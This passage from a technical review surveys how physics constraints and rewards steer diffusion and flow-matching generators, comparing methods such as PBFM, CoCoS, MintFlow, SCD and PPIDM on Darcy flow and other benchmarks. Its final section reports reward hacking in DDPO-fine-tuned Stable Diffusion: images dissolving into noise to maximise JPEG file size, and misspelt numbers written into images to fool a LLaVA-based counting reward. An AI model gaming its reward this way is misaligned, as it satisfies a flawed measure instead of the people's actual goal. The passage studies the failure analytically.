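*Physics vs Distributions* keeps the ordinary residual but changes how training combines it with the data. The method, physics-based flow matching (PBFM), aims for Pareto-optimal models, in which neither the residual nor the fit to the data can improve without worsening the other. At each training step, it computes a gradient for each loss and removes the part of each gradient that lies along the other. It then scales the two remainders to equal length and adds them. A small step in the resulting direction improves both losses unless the gradients are exactly opposed.

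Suppose the data gradient is (1, 0) and the residual gradient is (−5, 8.7), which is ten times as long and at 120° to it. A training step against their sum, (−4, 8.7), would raise the data loss. Removing from each gradient its component along the other leaves two remainders, which point along the unit vectors (0, 1) and (0.87, 0.5). The sum of these unit vectors points along (0.5, 0.87), which is at 60° to both gradients, so a small step against it lowers both losses. The length of the residual gradient no longer affects the direction, so the method needs no penalty weight.

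PBFM adds fresh noise during the first fifth of sampling, in addition to the forward steps that reduce Jensen's gap. The following results are for the Darcy data that Bien and colleagues used, with Wasserstein distances in hundredths.

| Darcy generator | Residual | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered flow matching | 4.16 | 0.059 |
| PBFM | 0.84 | 0.138 |
| PBFM without fresh noise | 0.83 | 1.470 |
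| PIDM | 0.022 | 3.103 |

PBFM cut the residual to a fifth, but its distance from the data more than doubled. Without the fresh noise, the distance was 25 times that of the unsteered model. The same noise made the unsteered model worse, so it seems to repair damage that the penalty did in training. Balanced gradients therefore did not prevent that damage. PIDM also used a different network, whose distances were two to four times larger even without a penalty, but that difference is too small to explain PIDM's value of 3.1.

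In the other two tests, PBFM improved both measures. For a turbulent flow that has to conserve mass, the residual and the Wasserstein distance each fell by about 40%. For the air around a pitching wing section, where pressure, density and temperature have to obey the ideal gas law, the residual fell by a factor of 33 and the distance by a third. Enforcing a correct constraint doesn't have to reduce fidelity, even if the constraint describes only part of what makes the data realistic.

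How well PBFM preserves the Darcy data is in dispute. Chang and colleagues re-evaluated the models with their own distance calculation and obtained 0.27 for PBFM and 0.098 for PIDM, which reverses the order. Bien and colleagues, using MMD and a small weight, found no loss of fidelity for PIDM. Results for the same method and data therefore depend on the weight and the distance measure.

Chang and colleagues prevent the collapse in permeability by training first on the data alone, then freezing the part of the network that produces the permeability so that the residual penalty can adjust only the pressure. On the same Darcy data, this lowered the residual by 44%, while the distance rose only from 0.0185 to 0.0193. The residual was still about eleven times PBFM's.

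## When the constraint is right but the steering is inexact

Even with a correct constraint and a well-trained generator, an inexact sampler can lower the residual while distorting the samples. An experimenter who deliberately introduces an error into the constraint therefore needs to know how much of the distortion the sampler would have caused with the correct constraint.

### Conditioning on a set with no volume

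A hard constraint requires a residual of exactly zero. In the plane, the points that satisfy it usually form a curve. A curve has no area, so a random point from a smooth distribution lands on it with probability zero, and the usual formula for conditional probability divides zero by zero. Conditioning on a thin region around the curve and letting it shrink avoids this, but the resulting distribution depends on the region's shape.

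This is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) recalls its classic form, in which points are spread evenly over a sphere and the problem is to find their distribution along a great circle. If the circle passes through both poles, a band of constant width around it gives an even distribution. A wedge between neighbouring meridians gives a distribution concentrated near the equator, because the wedge is widest there and narrows to nothing at the poles.

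Steering with a hard constraint runs into the same ambiguity. Let π(x) be the density of the base model and c(x) = 0 the constraint, and suppose that the constraint holds up to a tiny error, |c| ≤ ε. A step of length n at right angles to the curve changes c by about |∇c|·n. The strip of permitted points is therefore 2ε/|∇c| wide, and a short piece of the curve of length ds receives the probability

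π(x) · (2ε/|∇c(x)|) · ds.

Normalising removes 2ε, so the density along the curve is proportional to π(x)/|∇c(x)|. A Gaussian error of standard deviation γ gives the same result, because the integral of exp(−c²/2γ²) across the strip is √(2π)·γ/|∇c|. With several constraints, the gradients form the rows of a matrix J and the factor becomes

[det(JJᵀ)]^(−1/2),

which equals 1/|∇c| for a single constraint. This factor is the co-area correction, also known in molecular simulation as the Fixman correction.

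Projection methods move each sample to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. Points within a fixed distance of the curve form a strip of constant width, so projecting them gives a density proportional to π(x), without the factor. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Right Measure for Physics-Constrained Generation* that projection and residual guidance therefore misstate the uncertainty in scientific reconstructions.

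For example, let the constraint be g(x)·y = 0, where g is 1 for negative x and 4 for positive x, changing quickly but smoothly in between. The solutions form the x-axis. If the base model is a standard normal distribution in both x and y, projection sets y to zero and leaves half of the samples on each side. If the residual may instead differ slightly from zero, the allowed points form a strip around the axis that is four times narrower on the right, so only a fifth of the samples belong there. That share stays the same as the allowed error shrinks to zero, so the residual is zero for both splits.

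*The lion in the attic* (2020) treats the constant-width answer as canonical because it doesn't depend on the formula that describes the curve. Dividing the constraint above by g would leave the same solutions and restore the even split. The answer with the factor is better when the error in c has a physical meaning, as it does for a sensor. The choice of units then makes no difference. Replacing a pressure by its logarithm divides the gradient by the pressure, which is the same for every state that matches the reading. But rescaling the residual of an equation by a factor that varies from state to state does change the answer.

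Bien and colleagues treated the same factor as a distortion, because strong tilting leaves fewer samples where the residual is sensitive to error. The two assessments are compatible because they concern different problems. In their experiments, every real sample satisfied the equation, so any spread around the solutions was the generator's error. In a reconstruction problem, the base model correctly covers many states that violate the constraint, and the constraint adds new information.

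### How large the bias is

Xu and colleagues measured the bias on a one-dimensional Darcy problem, in which eight coefficients of the permeability must be inferred from three pressure readings. They obtained the correct distribution by rejection sampling, drawing coefficients from the prior, solving the equation and keeping the draws whose pressures matched the readings to within 0.003, about one in 4,000. The table gives Wasserstein-1 distances from this reference, averaged over the coefficients and three versions of the problem.

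| Method | Distance from reference | Error in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling, repeated | 0.009 | – |
| CoCoS, with the factor | 0.022 | 1% |
| CoCoS, without the factor | 0.071 | 3% |
| Soft constraint, error of 0.02 | 0.17 | 26% |
| Guidance | 0.22 | 56% |
| Nearest-point projection | 0.32 | 96% |

Xu and colleagues' sampler, CoCoS, takes small steps along the set of solutions, returns to the set after each step, and accepts or rejects the move with a probability that includes the factor. Leaving out the factor more than tripled the distance, but it was still less than a quarter of projection's, so the missing factor cannot be the main reason projection did so badly. The theorem that equates projection with a missing factor assumes that the base model's samples already lie close to the solutions, which isn't true of such a wide prior. In a separate four-dimensional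 test, multiplying the weights of projected samples by the factor raised the distance from 0.037 to 0.066.

The rest of the problem is easiest to see with a linear constraint, because its gradient is constant and the factor cancels. *Conditional Diffusion Under Linear Constraints* (2026) uses a distribution in which the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) each have probability 1/8 and (0, 5) has probability 3/4. Conditioning on x = y should discard (0, 5) and leave the other two points equally likely. Projection instead moves three quarters of the samples to (2.5, 2.5), where there are no data.

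A common form of guidance has a related error. It enforces x = y but uses the unconditioned score for movement along the diagonal. At high noise, the denoiser returns roughly the average of all three points, (0, 3.75), which pulls samples along the diagonal towards (1.9, 1.9). They should move towards (0, 0), the average of the two valid points.

The bias can also be negligible. On a version of Burgers' equation where the sensitivity varied little, CoCoS with the factor, CoCoS without it and projection all differed from the reference by at most 2.3 times its sampling noise. Another way to avoid the problem is to draw coefficients from the prior, simulate the resulting noisy readings, and train a conditional generator on the pairs. Xu and colleagues prove that this method converges to the distribution with the factor as the noise shrinks, because it never imposes a constraint after training.

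### Guidance towards a correct reward

Steering with a reward avoids the problem of zero volume because the tilted distribution is well defined, but that distribution is hard to sample from. Exact guidance needs the gradient of log h(xₜ), where h(xₜ) is the average of exp(λ·r(x)) over all the clean samples x that could have produced the noisy sample xₜ. Practical methods estimate this average from k such samples, which is called plug-in estimation.

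*Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) shows that this estimate causes reward hacking even when the reward is quadratic and the base model is Gaussian. With k = 1, the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves λ times the gradient of the reward at one random sample. Over many small steps the randomness averages out, so the sampler follows the gradient of the average reward. The exact rule instead follows the gradient of the logarithm of an average of exponentials.

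For a base curve of variance s² and the reward −(x−a)², the plug-in pull is too strong by a factor of 1 + 2λv, where v is the variance of the clean samples that could have produced the noisy one. DPS exaggerates the pull in the same way on a bell curve. The results below use z = λs².

| | Exact tilt | Plug-in, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the way the mean moves to a | 2z/(1+2z) | 2√z·e^(−z)·∫₀^√z e^(w²) dw |
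| Variance | s²/(1+2z) | s²·e^(−2z) |

The plug-in fraction exceeds 1 when z is above about 0.85, so the average sample lands beyond the point with the highest reward. It overshoots because the denoiser's estimate lies close to the base mean at high noise, and the sampler has to push the noisy sample a long way before the estimate reaches a. As the noise falls, the sample turns out to have gone too far.

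One of Dandapanthula and Boffi's tests has s² = 0.5, λ = 3 and a target 2.5 away from the base mean. In the direction of the target, the exact tilt has a mean of 1.88 and a standard deviation of 0.35, while the plug-in samples have a mean of 3.07 and a standard deviation of 0.16. The plug-in samples' average squared distance from the target is 0.35, compared with 0.52 for the exact tilt. They therefore score higher on the reward, which is correct, even though they come from the wrong distribution.

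Drawing more clean samples per step helps very little. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the samples obtained with k draws differ from those obtained with one draw by at most a constant times √(log k). Doubling the bound for k = 8 would take 4,096 draws. They instead reduce the reward weight at high noise, replacing λ with λ/(1+2λv). This adds no computation and is exact when the data follow a bell curve with equal variance in all directions. For other data, v is unknown and the user has to tune it.

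Plug-in guidance also cannot shift probability between distant clusters of samples. Suppose the base model has two equal clusters, at −5 and +5, and the reward is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. The reward is flat except at zero, so the plug-in gradient vanishes and half of the samples remain in each cluster for any finite k. The exact tilt would put a fraction 1/(1+e^(−λ)) in the positive cluster, or 99.3% for λ = 5.

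Best-of-n selection, which generates n samples and keeps the one with the highest reward, can choose between clusters. It picks a positive sample with probability 1 − 2^(−n). In the experiment, positive samples made up 50% of the output without selection, 74% for n = 2, 93% for n = 4 and 99.6% for n = 8. But this probability doesn't depend on λ, so best-of-n reproduces the tilt only if n suits λ. For λ = 1, the exact share is 73%, which n = 2 already exceeds.

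The two faults can change the spread of the samples in opposite directions. On a checkerboard of 18 separate squares with a smooth reward centred on one point, the total variance was 0.46 for the exact tilt and 1.93 for plug-in guidance, because plug-in guidance left too many samples in distant squares. With k = 8, the variance was still 1.40.

Dandapanthula and Boffi also tested FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. When they rewarded blue images, plain guidance washed out a fox's orange fur, while the reduced weight kept the fur orange and turned the sweater and background blue. Each setting had only four images, and the formulas above don't apply exactly because the guidance rescaled each gradient to unit length.

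A second FLUX.1 test rewarded images in which another model could read the word "ECLIPSE" on a neon sign. The average probability that the sign was legible was 0.78 without guidance, 0.63 with plain guidance and 0.83 with the reduced weight. Choosing the best of 16 unguided images gave 0.90. The reward fell under plain guidance, so "failure to optimise" describes that result better than "reward hacking", the term Dandapanthula and Boffi use. With 20 images per setting, the evidence for the fall is modest.

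### Applying the constraint to finished samples

Many of these errors arise because the method has to judge a sample before it is finished. Zhang and colleagues avoid this with physics-informed distillation. They first train an ordinary diffusion model, the teacher, on the data alone. Its deterministic sampler turns each noise input ε into one finished sample x₀. A second network, the student, learns to produce x₀ from ε in a single step, with the loss

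|y − x₀|² + λ·|R(y)|²,

where y is the student's output. Since each ε has only one x₀, there is no average over possible clean samples and therefore no Jensen's gap. If x₀ satisfies a correct equation, the ideal output is x₀ itself. Otherwise the output moves towards the solutions, and as λ grows it ends at the nearest one. An ideal student with a large penalty would therefore perform a projection, with the bias described above. That bias is small if the teacher's samples already lie close to the solutions. A wrong equation would still pull the student away from accurate samples.

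The table shows results for Darcy flow. The Fréchet distance compares the averages and covariances of features that a pretrained network extracts from generated and real fields. ECI corrects estimates of the finished sample during sampling, in this case only at the boundaries. D-Flow searches for starting noise that leads to a low residual.

| Darcy generator | Squared residual (×10⁻⁴) | Fréchet distance |
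|---|---|---|
| Teacher, unsteered | 1.59 | 0.78 |
| ECI | 1.58 | 0.92 |
| PIDM | 1.24 | 1.98 |
| DiffusionPDE | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| D-Flow | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Student, one step | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Student with refined noise | 0.15 | 0.39 |

The one-step student cut the squared residual to a seventh of the teacher's without moving further from the data. PIDM and DiffusionPDE, which use the denoiser's average, lowered it by about a quarter to a third and moved much further from the data. The method in the last row also searches over the student's input noise to lower the residual further. This search also cut the error in the fields' standard deviation to a fortieth, which is surprising because the residual doesn't measure how varied the samples are. The Darcy comparison is more reliable than those for the other equations, because PIDM's scores for Burgers' equation exactly match its scores for Poisson's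 equation on three of four measures, which suggests a copying error.

Park, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *MintFlow*, correct the sample earlier and need no further training. MintFlow runs a finished flow-matching model once and measures the violation H of the final sample. It then goes back to an intermediate state and makes the smallest change that should remove the violation. For a single constraint, this change is

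δ = −Aᵀ·H/|A|²,

where A is the gradient of the final violation with respect to the intermediate state. The unchanged model then completes the sample, which gives it a chance to turn the correction into something realistic. The remaining violation is at most proportional to |δ|², and the method can repeat the correction if that is too large.

Park and colleagues compared the methods on heat flow and a chemical reaction with diffusion. The constraints covered the initial state, the boundaries and conservation, but not the full equation. They measured how far the samples were from numerical solutions under the same conditions using the Wasserstein-2 distance, the square root of an average squared distance.

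| Method | Heat: residual | Heat: distance | Reaction: residual | Reaction: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.0052 | 0.049 | 1.9 | 0.021 |
| DiffusionPDE | 0.019 | 0.074 | 0.96 | 0.037 |
| D-Flow | 0.0047 | 0.041 | 0.44 | 0.041 |
| ECI | 2.3×10⁻⁷ | 0.45 | 8.0×10⁻⁶ | 0.16 |
| PCFM | 1.3×10⁻⁷ | 0.45 | 8.1×10⁻⁶ | 0.16 |
| MintFlow | 3.6×10⁻⁶ | 0.015 | 3.2×10⁻⁴ | 0.019 |

ECI and PCFM, a method that repeatedly projects samples during generation, had by far the lowest residuals and the largest distances, so someone choosing by residual would pick the two methods that fit the data worst. Their samples also violated the physics that the constraint left out. When Park and colleagues solved the heat equation from each sample's own initial state, the error was about 0.45 for both methods, 0.056 for the unsteered model and 0.012 for MintFlow.

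Correcting the samples later in the flow satisfied the constraint better but moved them further from the base distribution, because a correction with little of the flow left amounts to a projection.

Park and colleagues prove that a small correction keeps the samples close to the unsteered distribution. This doesn't guarantee the correct conditional distribution, which may be far from the unsteered one. In the example with three points, exact conditioning discards three quarters of the samples, whereas a method that corrects every sample keeps them all in its output.

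### Separating the two errors

The cleanest way to separate sampler error from specification error is to make four runs, pairing the correct and the wrong constraint with the practical sampler and an exact one. The bell-curve example worked by hand shows why all four are useful. In it, the real data are all 0, the base model is a standard bell curve, the wrong constraint is x = 1, and λ is 9. The table gives the average true residual, which is 1 without steering.

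| Sampler | Correct constraint | Wrong constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tilting | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| DPS | 0.0001 | 1.39 |

The exact runs show that the wrong constraint accounts for 0.81 of the 1.39 rise between the two DPS runs. The other 0.58 arises because DPS steers too strongly, which magnifies the constraint's error. A reader who compared only the DPS runs would attribute the whole rise to the wrong constraint. With exact sampling, steering towards the wrong point still leaves the samples slightly better than no steering, but with DPS it makes them worse.

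Judged by the true residual, the run with DPS and the correct constraint looks flawless, but only because the real data happen to have no spread. Its samples are bunched far too tightly for the tilted distribution, and comparing them with the exact samples would show this.

Exact samplers are available only for small problems. Rejection sampling soon requires a very large number of draws. When Xu and colleagues halved the tolerance from 0.003 to 0.0015, they needed 540 million draws to collect 18,000 samples. A sampler that is exact only in the long run can also give misleading results. They tried Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard method that explores a distribution through a long chain of moves. As they reduced the assumed error in the constraint from 0.01 to 0.001, the effective size of 24,000 samples fell from 737 independent samples to 21, and their distance from the reference rose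 from 0.044 to 0.113. A useful check is to start the chain from two very different places. CoCoS passed this test on the 16-coefficient Darcy problem, with distances of 0.016 and 0.015.

Zhang and colleagues removed a different source of error, the network's approximation of the score, by testing DPS on a mixture of two clusters whose score they could calculate exactly. Each cluster lay on its own horizontal line, and the constraint correctly specified the line. DPS still failed to keep its samples on that line, so neither network error nor a wrong constraint can explain the failure.

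A run with the correct constraint is worthwhile even without an exact sampler. PIDM's distance from the data exceeded the unsteered model's by 0.13 thousandths on the unit circle, where the constraint was correct, and by 30.4 thousandths on the flattened circle, where it was wrong. Nearly all of the harm therefore depended on the constraint being wrong, although the training method may have magnified it.

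## Models that can overrule or correct their constraint

A penalty keeps pulling samples towards a wrong constraint no matter how clearly the data contradict it. Three methods published in 2025 give the data more influence. Softly constrained denoisers learn how far to follow the constraint. A fine-tuning method estimates the unknown coefficients of an equation while it steers the model, and a third method uses only those terms of an equation that scientists trust. All three still depend on some knowledge of the truth, either from the training data or from the choice of what to trust.

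### A denoiser that learns how far to follow the constraint

Yeom-Song and colleagues build the constraint into the denoiser and leave it out of the loss. An ordinary network first produces an estimate y of the clean sample. The softly constrained denoiser (SCD) then outputs

D = y + γ(xₜ, t)·σₜ²·∇log l(y), where l(y) = exp(−|R(y)|).

The function l equals 1 where the residual is zero and shrinks as the violation grows, so its gradient points towards a smaller violation. A small second network computes γ, and both networks learn from the ordinary denoising loss. The formula comes from guidance methods like DPS, but it uses the gradient only at y, not through the whole network. A training step took 148 milliseconds instead of 110, and sampling slowed by about a third.

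The best output D is still the conditional mean m, because the denoising loss is |D − m|² plus a constant. SCD can reach D = m, for example by setting y = m and γ = 0, so a wrong constraint doesn't shift the optimum. When D = m, Tweedie's formula gives the correct score. This fits the earlier results, in which SCD stayed close to the data on the flattened circle.

To see what γ does, fix y and write v for the gradient and η for γσₜ². The loss is smallest at

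η = v·(m − y)/|v|².

The correction ηv is then the projection of the base network's error onto the constraint's gradient. Take the unit circle, where log l(y) = −(|y| − 1)², and suppose y is 0.03 inside the circle and 0.04 too far along it. The gradient points outwards with length 0.06, so η is 0.5 and the correction removes the radial error. The squared error falls from 0.0025 to 0.0016, so the constraint explains 36% of it. η would be zero if the whole error ran along the circle, because the constraint would explain none of it, or if y were already ideal. Strictly, γ is a step size, and the explained share is the squared cosine of the angle between the error and the gradient.

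The formula also allows γ to be negative, so a constraint with the wrong target can still supply a useful direction. Suppose the base network returns a radius of 0.7 in the dent, where a real point might lie at 0.6. The constraint's gradient points outwards with length 0.6, so η = −1/6 moves the output inwards to exactly 0.6.

γ doesn't show whether a constraint is correct. In the dent, y = 0.6 with η = 0 gives the same output and the same loss as y = 0.7 with η = −1/6.

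The published proof is also weaker than the argument above. It looks for points where the derivatives of the loss vanish. The derivative with respect to η gives only v·(D − m) = 0, which means that the remaining error is perpendicular to the gradient. The derivative with respect to y gives

(I + ηH)(D − m) = 0,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of log l. This implies D = m unless I + ηH is singular. On the circle, it is singular at η = 0.5, where every y lands at radius 1. If y already lies on the circle and the real point is at 0.6, both derivatives vanish although the output is wrong. This is a saddle point, because changing y and η together can lower the loss, so the random steps of training would usually move away from it.

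The gradient can become very large at high noise, so Yeom-Song and colleagues multiply the correction by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the noise level rises. This also limits the constraint's influence where Jensen's gap is largest.

SCD needs a differentiable constraint and clean training data, and it doesn't guarantee that samples satisfy the constraint. If the real data violate the constraint, an ideal SCD will violate it equally. Yeom-Song and colleagues leave for future work a version that would follow the constraint more closely but lose some fidelity. They also suggest giving the constraint learnable parameters.

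### Estimating coefficients during fine-tuning

A generator may have learned only pressure fields, while the equation also contains the material's permeability. *Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Models for Generation and Inverse Problems* (Tauberschmidt, Fellenz and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes such a generator to produce both. The equation's coefficients are unknown, but its form is fixed.

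The reward has to tolerate noisy data. In their Darcy experiment, the noise in the pressure has a standard deviation of 0.0001, roughly 1% of the peak pressure. On their 64 by 64 grid, the usual formula for second derivatives would turn this into errors of about 5 where the permeability is 3, and 21 where it is 12. The source they are supposed to balance is only 1. Tauberschmidt and colleagues therefore multiply the equation by a smooth bump ψ that is zero outside a small patch, and integrate. Integration by parts moves one derivative from the pressure u to the bump, which leaves

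∫ (K∇u·∇ψ − f·ψ).

This is the weak form of the equation. It contains only first derivatives of u, and the integral averages out much of the noise. The reward is minus the average square of this integral over many randomly placed bumps.

Before fine-tuning, a network φ learns to map a finished field to the coefficients that give it the lowest weak residual. Generation then starts from noise for both the field x and the coefficients α, and time t runs from 0 to 1. At each step, the original model's velocity v gives a forecast of the finished field,

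x̂ = x + (1 − t)·v(x),

and the coefficients head for φ(x̂) with velocity (φ(x̂) − α)/(1 − t). Fine-tuning learns corrections to both velocities. It uses Adjoint Matching, a method that carries the reward's gradient back from the finished sample and aims for the tilted distribution. An optional anchor penalises coefficients for moving away from those that φ finds for the original model's sample.

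The table compares four experiments without the anchor, all at a reward weight of 100,000. Clean numerical solutions of the assumed equation have an average weak residual of 1. Both MMD columns measure distance from those solutions.

| Experiment | Mismatch between data and assumed equation | Weak residual | MMD, fields | MMD, coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy flow | Noise in the data | 3.56 → 1.15 | 0.005 → 0.006 | 0.011 → 0.006 |
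| Elastic solid | Boundary moves by 0.10 in the data, 0.075 in the equation | 15.9 → 3.04 | 0.24 → 0.14 | 0.05 → 0.25 |
| Helmholtz waves | Damped in the data, undamped in the equation | 15.0 → 4.30 | 0.18 → 0.07 | 0.03 → 0.04 |
| Stokes flow | Body force of 2 in the data, none in the equation | 305 → 7.0 | 0.22 → 0.57 | 0.05 → 0.22 |

The method works well on Darcy flow, where the equation is right and only the measurements are noisy. Estimating the coefficients jointly matters here. With φ frozen and no separate flow for the coefficients, the MMD for fields was at least 0.24 at every weight tested. Raising the weight from 5,000 to 100 million raised the weak residual from 1.84 to 3.72, slightly above its value without fine-tuning. Exact tilting can't increase its own penalty, so training must have failed to reach its target.

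In the other three experiments, Tauberschmidt and colleagues treat the assumed equation as true and the data as needing correction. This is the reverse of the tests on the circle, so a good score has a different meaning. Real materials absorb some sound, so the damped waves in the Helmholtz data are more realistic than the undamped ones in the equation. The lower MMD means that the samples moved towards undamped waves. For someone who wanted to reproduce the damped ones, this would probably make the samples less accurate.

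The Stokes results are poor even if the assumed equation is right. Fine-tuning cut the weak residual by a factor of 44, but the velocity fields moved further from real solutions of that equation. Only one of the 13 settings tested produced fields closer to real solutions than the original generator's. The viscosities also moved away from their correct distribution, so the generator may have lowered the residual partly by changing the viscosity.

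A wrong equation often leads to wrong coefficients. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) describes a machine that would turn an effort x into 0.65x units of work without friction, but friction reduces this to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). Someone who ignores friction fits βx to measurements at efforts up to 4. With 11 measurements, the estimate of β is 0.562, with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91, it is 0.571, with a standard deviation of 0.012. The extra data hardly change the estimate but shrink its standard deviation, which leaves the true value of 0.65 almost seven standard deviations away.

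Statisticians often add an unknown discrepancy δ(x) to the formula to represent what it leaves out. This widens the uncertainty, but for every β there is some δ that fits perfectly, so the data alone can't determine β. O'Hagan recommends using outside knowledge, here that friction has no effect at very low effort and reduces output increasingly as effort rises. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) reports a more encouraging result on simulated pressure data. The bias in an estimated resistance grew as the assumed model departed further from the true one, but with a discrepancy term, the estimates had reasonable uncertainties.

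The anchor in Tauberschmidt and colleagues' method supplies a different kind of outside information, the coefficients inferred before fine-tuning. In the elasticity experiment, an anchor weight of 1,000 lowered the coefficients' MMD from 0.25 to 0.07 and the fields' MMD from 0.14 to 0.09, but raised the weak residual from 3.0 to 6.8. The anchor helps only if the original coefficient estimates are good. On noisy Darcy data, these estimates contain artefacts, and the anchor preserves some of them.

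The residual left after fine-tuning may reveal a mismatch between the data and the assumed equation. In the table, it comes close to 1 only for Darcy flow, the one experiment with a correct equation. Tauberschmidt and colleagues also varied the assumed force in the Stokes problem from 0 to 2. Fine-tuning cut the residual at least tenfold at every value, but the residual approached 1 only as the assumed force approached the true value of 2. An engineer could make the same comparison without knowing the true force, because the reference level comes from solving the assumed equation. A high value would show that the data and the equation disagree, but not which of them is wrong. An error that the coefficients can absorb might not show up in the residual.

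### Using only the trusted terms

Sometimes scientists know which part of an equation is unreliable. Xu and Li (2025), in *Partial Physics Informed Diffusion Model for Ocean Chlorophyll Concentration Reconstruction*, study chlorophyll, a pigment that indicates how much plant plankton the sea contains. Its concentration x changes according to

∂x/∂t + ∇·(u·x) = ∇·(D∇x) + growth and loss.

The left side describes how currents with known velocity u carry the plankton. The right side contains mixing and biology, which are much harder to measure. Xu and Li define φ(x) as the left side alone. Setting it to zero, as PIDM does in their comparison, would mean that plankton neither mixes nor grows.

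Their method, PPIDM, instead requires the denoiser's output z to have the same φ as the real sample x₀. The penalty is

|φ(z) − φ(x₀)|²,

with a weight that rises as the noise falls. Suppose the water is still and growth raises the concentration by 0.2 a day. PIDM pushes φ towards 0, whereas PPIDM pushes it towards 0.2. The training data supply the effect of the biology, and nobody has to write an equation for it.

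With fixed currents, φ is linear, so the penalty equals |φ(z − x₀)|². This is the anchored penalty of Bien and colleagues without its normalisation, though they assume real data satisfy the equation exactly. Averaging over all clean samples behind xₜ, with m as their mean, gives |φ(z − m)|² plus a constant. This is smallest at z = m, so the penalty leaves the ideal denoiser unchanged. The same holds for any linear φ, so even wrong currents would do no harm in the ideal case. But if different clean samples behind xₜ have different currents, the optimum becomes a weighted average that may differ from m.

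PPIDM can then help only by reducing the errors of an imperfect network. Xu and Li tested it on chlorophyll in the Southern Ocean between 2008 and 2012, using a reconstruction that combines a simulation with observations. Each sequence had 20 frames, three days apart. For infilling, the generator received the first and last frames and generated the 18 in between. For prediction, it received the first ten and generated the next ten. The table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE).

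| Method | Infilling | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| PIDM, with φ = 0 | 0.538 | 0.491 |
| CoCoGen, with φ = 0 late in sampling | 0.460 | 0.309 |
| Unsteered | 0.410 | 0.306 |
| DPS, late in sampling | 0.393 | 0.298 |
| PPIDM | 0.270 | 0.268 |

Because PIDM treated the incomplete equation as complete, it performed worse than a model using no physics. Matching φ to the data reduced error relative to the unsteered model by 34% for infilling and 12% for prediction. In one region, 20 PIDM reconstructions had an average RMSE of 0.654 with a standard deviation of only 0.0005, so PIDM was consistently wrong. Judging reliability by agreement between repeated runs would have led to choosing the worst method.

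The RMSE doesn't show whether PPIDM preserves the data distribution. If a sample and the real sequence are independent draws from the same distribution, their average squared difference is twice the variance. A generator that always returns the mean has half that squared error, so its RMSE is 29% lower, even though its samples are all identical. PPIDM's 34% gain is slightly larger, but Xu and Li report neither likelihoods nor distances between distributions.

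The best weight also varied by region, from a moderate penalty in one to a strong penalty in another. Xu and Li attribute this to differences in how much currents or biology control the plankton. They compared these weights on test regions before using a weight of 0.1 throughout, so the reported gain may be a little optimistic. Choosing a weight for each region would require complete sequences from that region.

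### When the data are scarce, biased or missing

Suppose the training fields correspond to an inflow of 10, while the equation specifies 12.5. An ideal SCD reproduces the fields with an inflow of 10, and so does a generator trained with PPIDM's penalty, because a fixed source cancels when φ(x₀) is subtracted from φ(z). Fine-tuning on the weak residual moves the samples towards 12.5, unless an unknown coefficient absorbs the difference. SCD and PPIDM give the right answer if the flow meter that supplied the 12.5 is wrong, but only fine-tuning improves the samples if the pressure gauges behind the training data are wrong. The disagreement between data and equation looks the same in both cases, so someone has to check one of the instruments to find out which is wrong.

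Small datasets weaken SCD's protection, because its guarantee assumes unlimited data. If the training set contained no points from the dent, the networks would apply what they had learned on the rest of the circle, and the samples would probably complete the circle. O'Hagan finds the same limit with his machine. A learned discrepancy improves predictions within the measured range, but more measurements at efforts up to 4 don't help predict the output at 6.

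A wrong equation can still make a small dataset more useful within the range of the data. *Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification* trains a solver together with a learned correction to its equation. For a stretchable solid, the correction reduced the displacement error to less than a fifth of the wrong equation's. The solver and correction together also made better use of limited observations than a standard network trained without the equation. *Hybrid Generative Modeling for Incomplete Physics* (2025) also learns missing terms from limited data, even when no observation is matched to a particular simulation.

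PPIDM needs complete, noise-free sequences for training, but *Ambient Physics* (Abdul Majid, Daras and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion model on partial observations alone. It hides some of the measured values and trains the network to predict them. The network cannot distinguish these values from the ones that were never measured, so it has to make plausible predictions everywhere. Hiding a single measured point was enough. The method reduced the average error by 63% compared with earlier diffusion methods, which require complete fields for training. It can't correct an error that all the measurements share, because the hidden values contain the same error.

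Without any data, SCD and PPIDM have no loss to train on. The fine-tuning method needs no new data, but it starts from a generator already trained on some. Even a correct equation is a poor substitute for data on its own. When Bastek and colleagues trained a model on the circle penalty without the denoising loss, all its samples converged to a single point.

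## Image generators optimised for a learned score

In the physical examples, an experimenter could plant an error in an equation and calculate its effect. Designers of text-to-image generators want images that match the prompt and that people like, but nobody can write that down as an equation. They instead optimise a substitute, often a neural network trained on human ratings. Nobody knows exactly how the substitute differs from what the designers want, so an experimenter can't calculate the effect of that difference in the same way.

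### Noise and misspelt turtles

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open text-to-image model, using denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which treats each denoising step as an action. The random sampler draws each step from a bell curve around the network's prediction, so the probability of a step has a simple formula, unlike the probability of a finished image. The generator produces a batch of images, a reward function scores them, and training makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more probable. The reward function can be any program that returns a number.

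One reward was the size of the image file after JPEG compression, and each prompt named an animal. JPEG needs little space for smooth areas and a lot for fine irregular detail, so the generator added sharp edges and high-frequency noise. With more training, the animals disappeared and only noise remained. The reward measured file size exactly but did not require the image to show an animal, so pure noise scored well. Correct equations have the same weakness when states unlike any in the data also satisfy them.

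The other exploit relied on a faulty measurement. For prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, the reward was the similarity between the prompt and a description of the image generated by the model LLaVA. The generator learned to write the number into the image. One example has "sixx ttutttas" above a picture of eight turtles. LLaVA's description gave the written number, so an image with the wrong number of animals earned a high reward. The error can be found by counting the turtles, but not from the score.

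A reward can also be independent of the prompt. The LAION aesthetic predictor, trained on human ratings of images, takes only the image as input. *PRDP* (2024) shows that DDPO generates similar images for all prompts when trained on this predictor for long enough.

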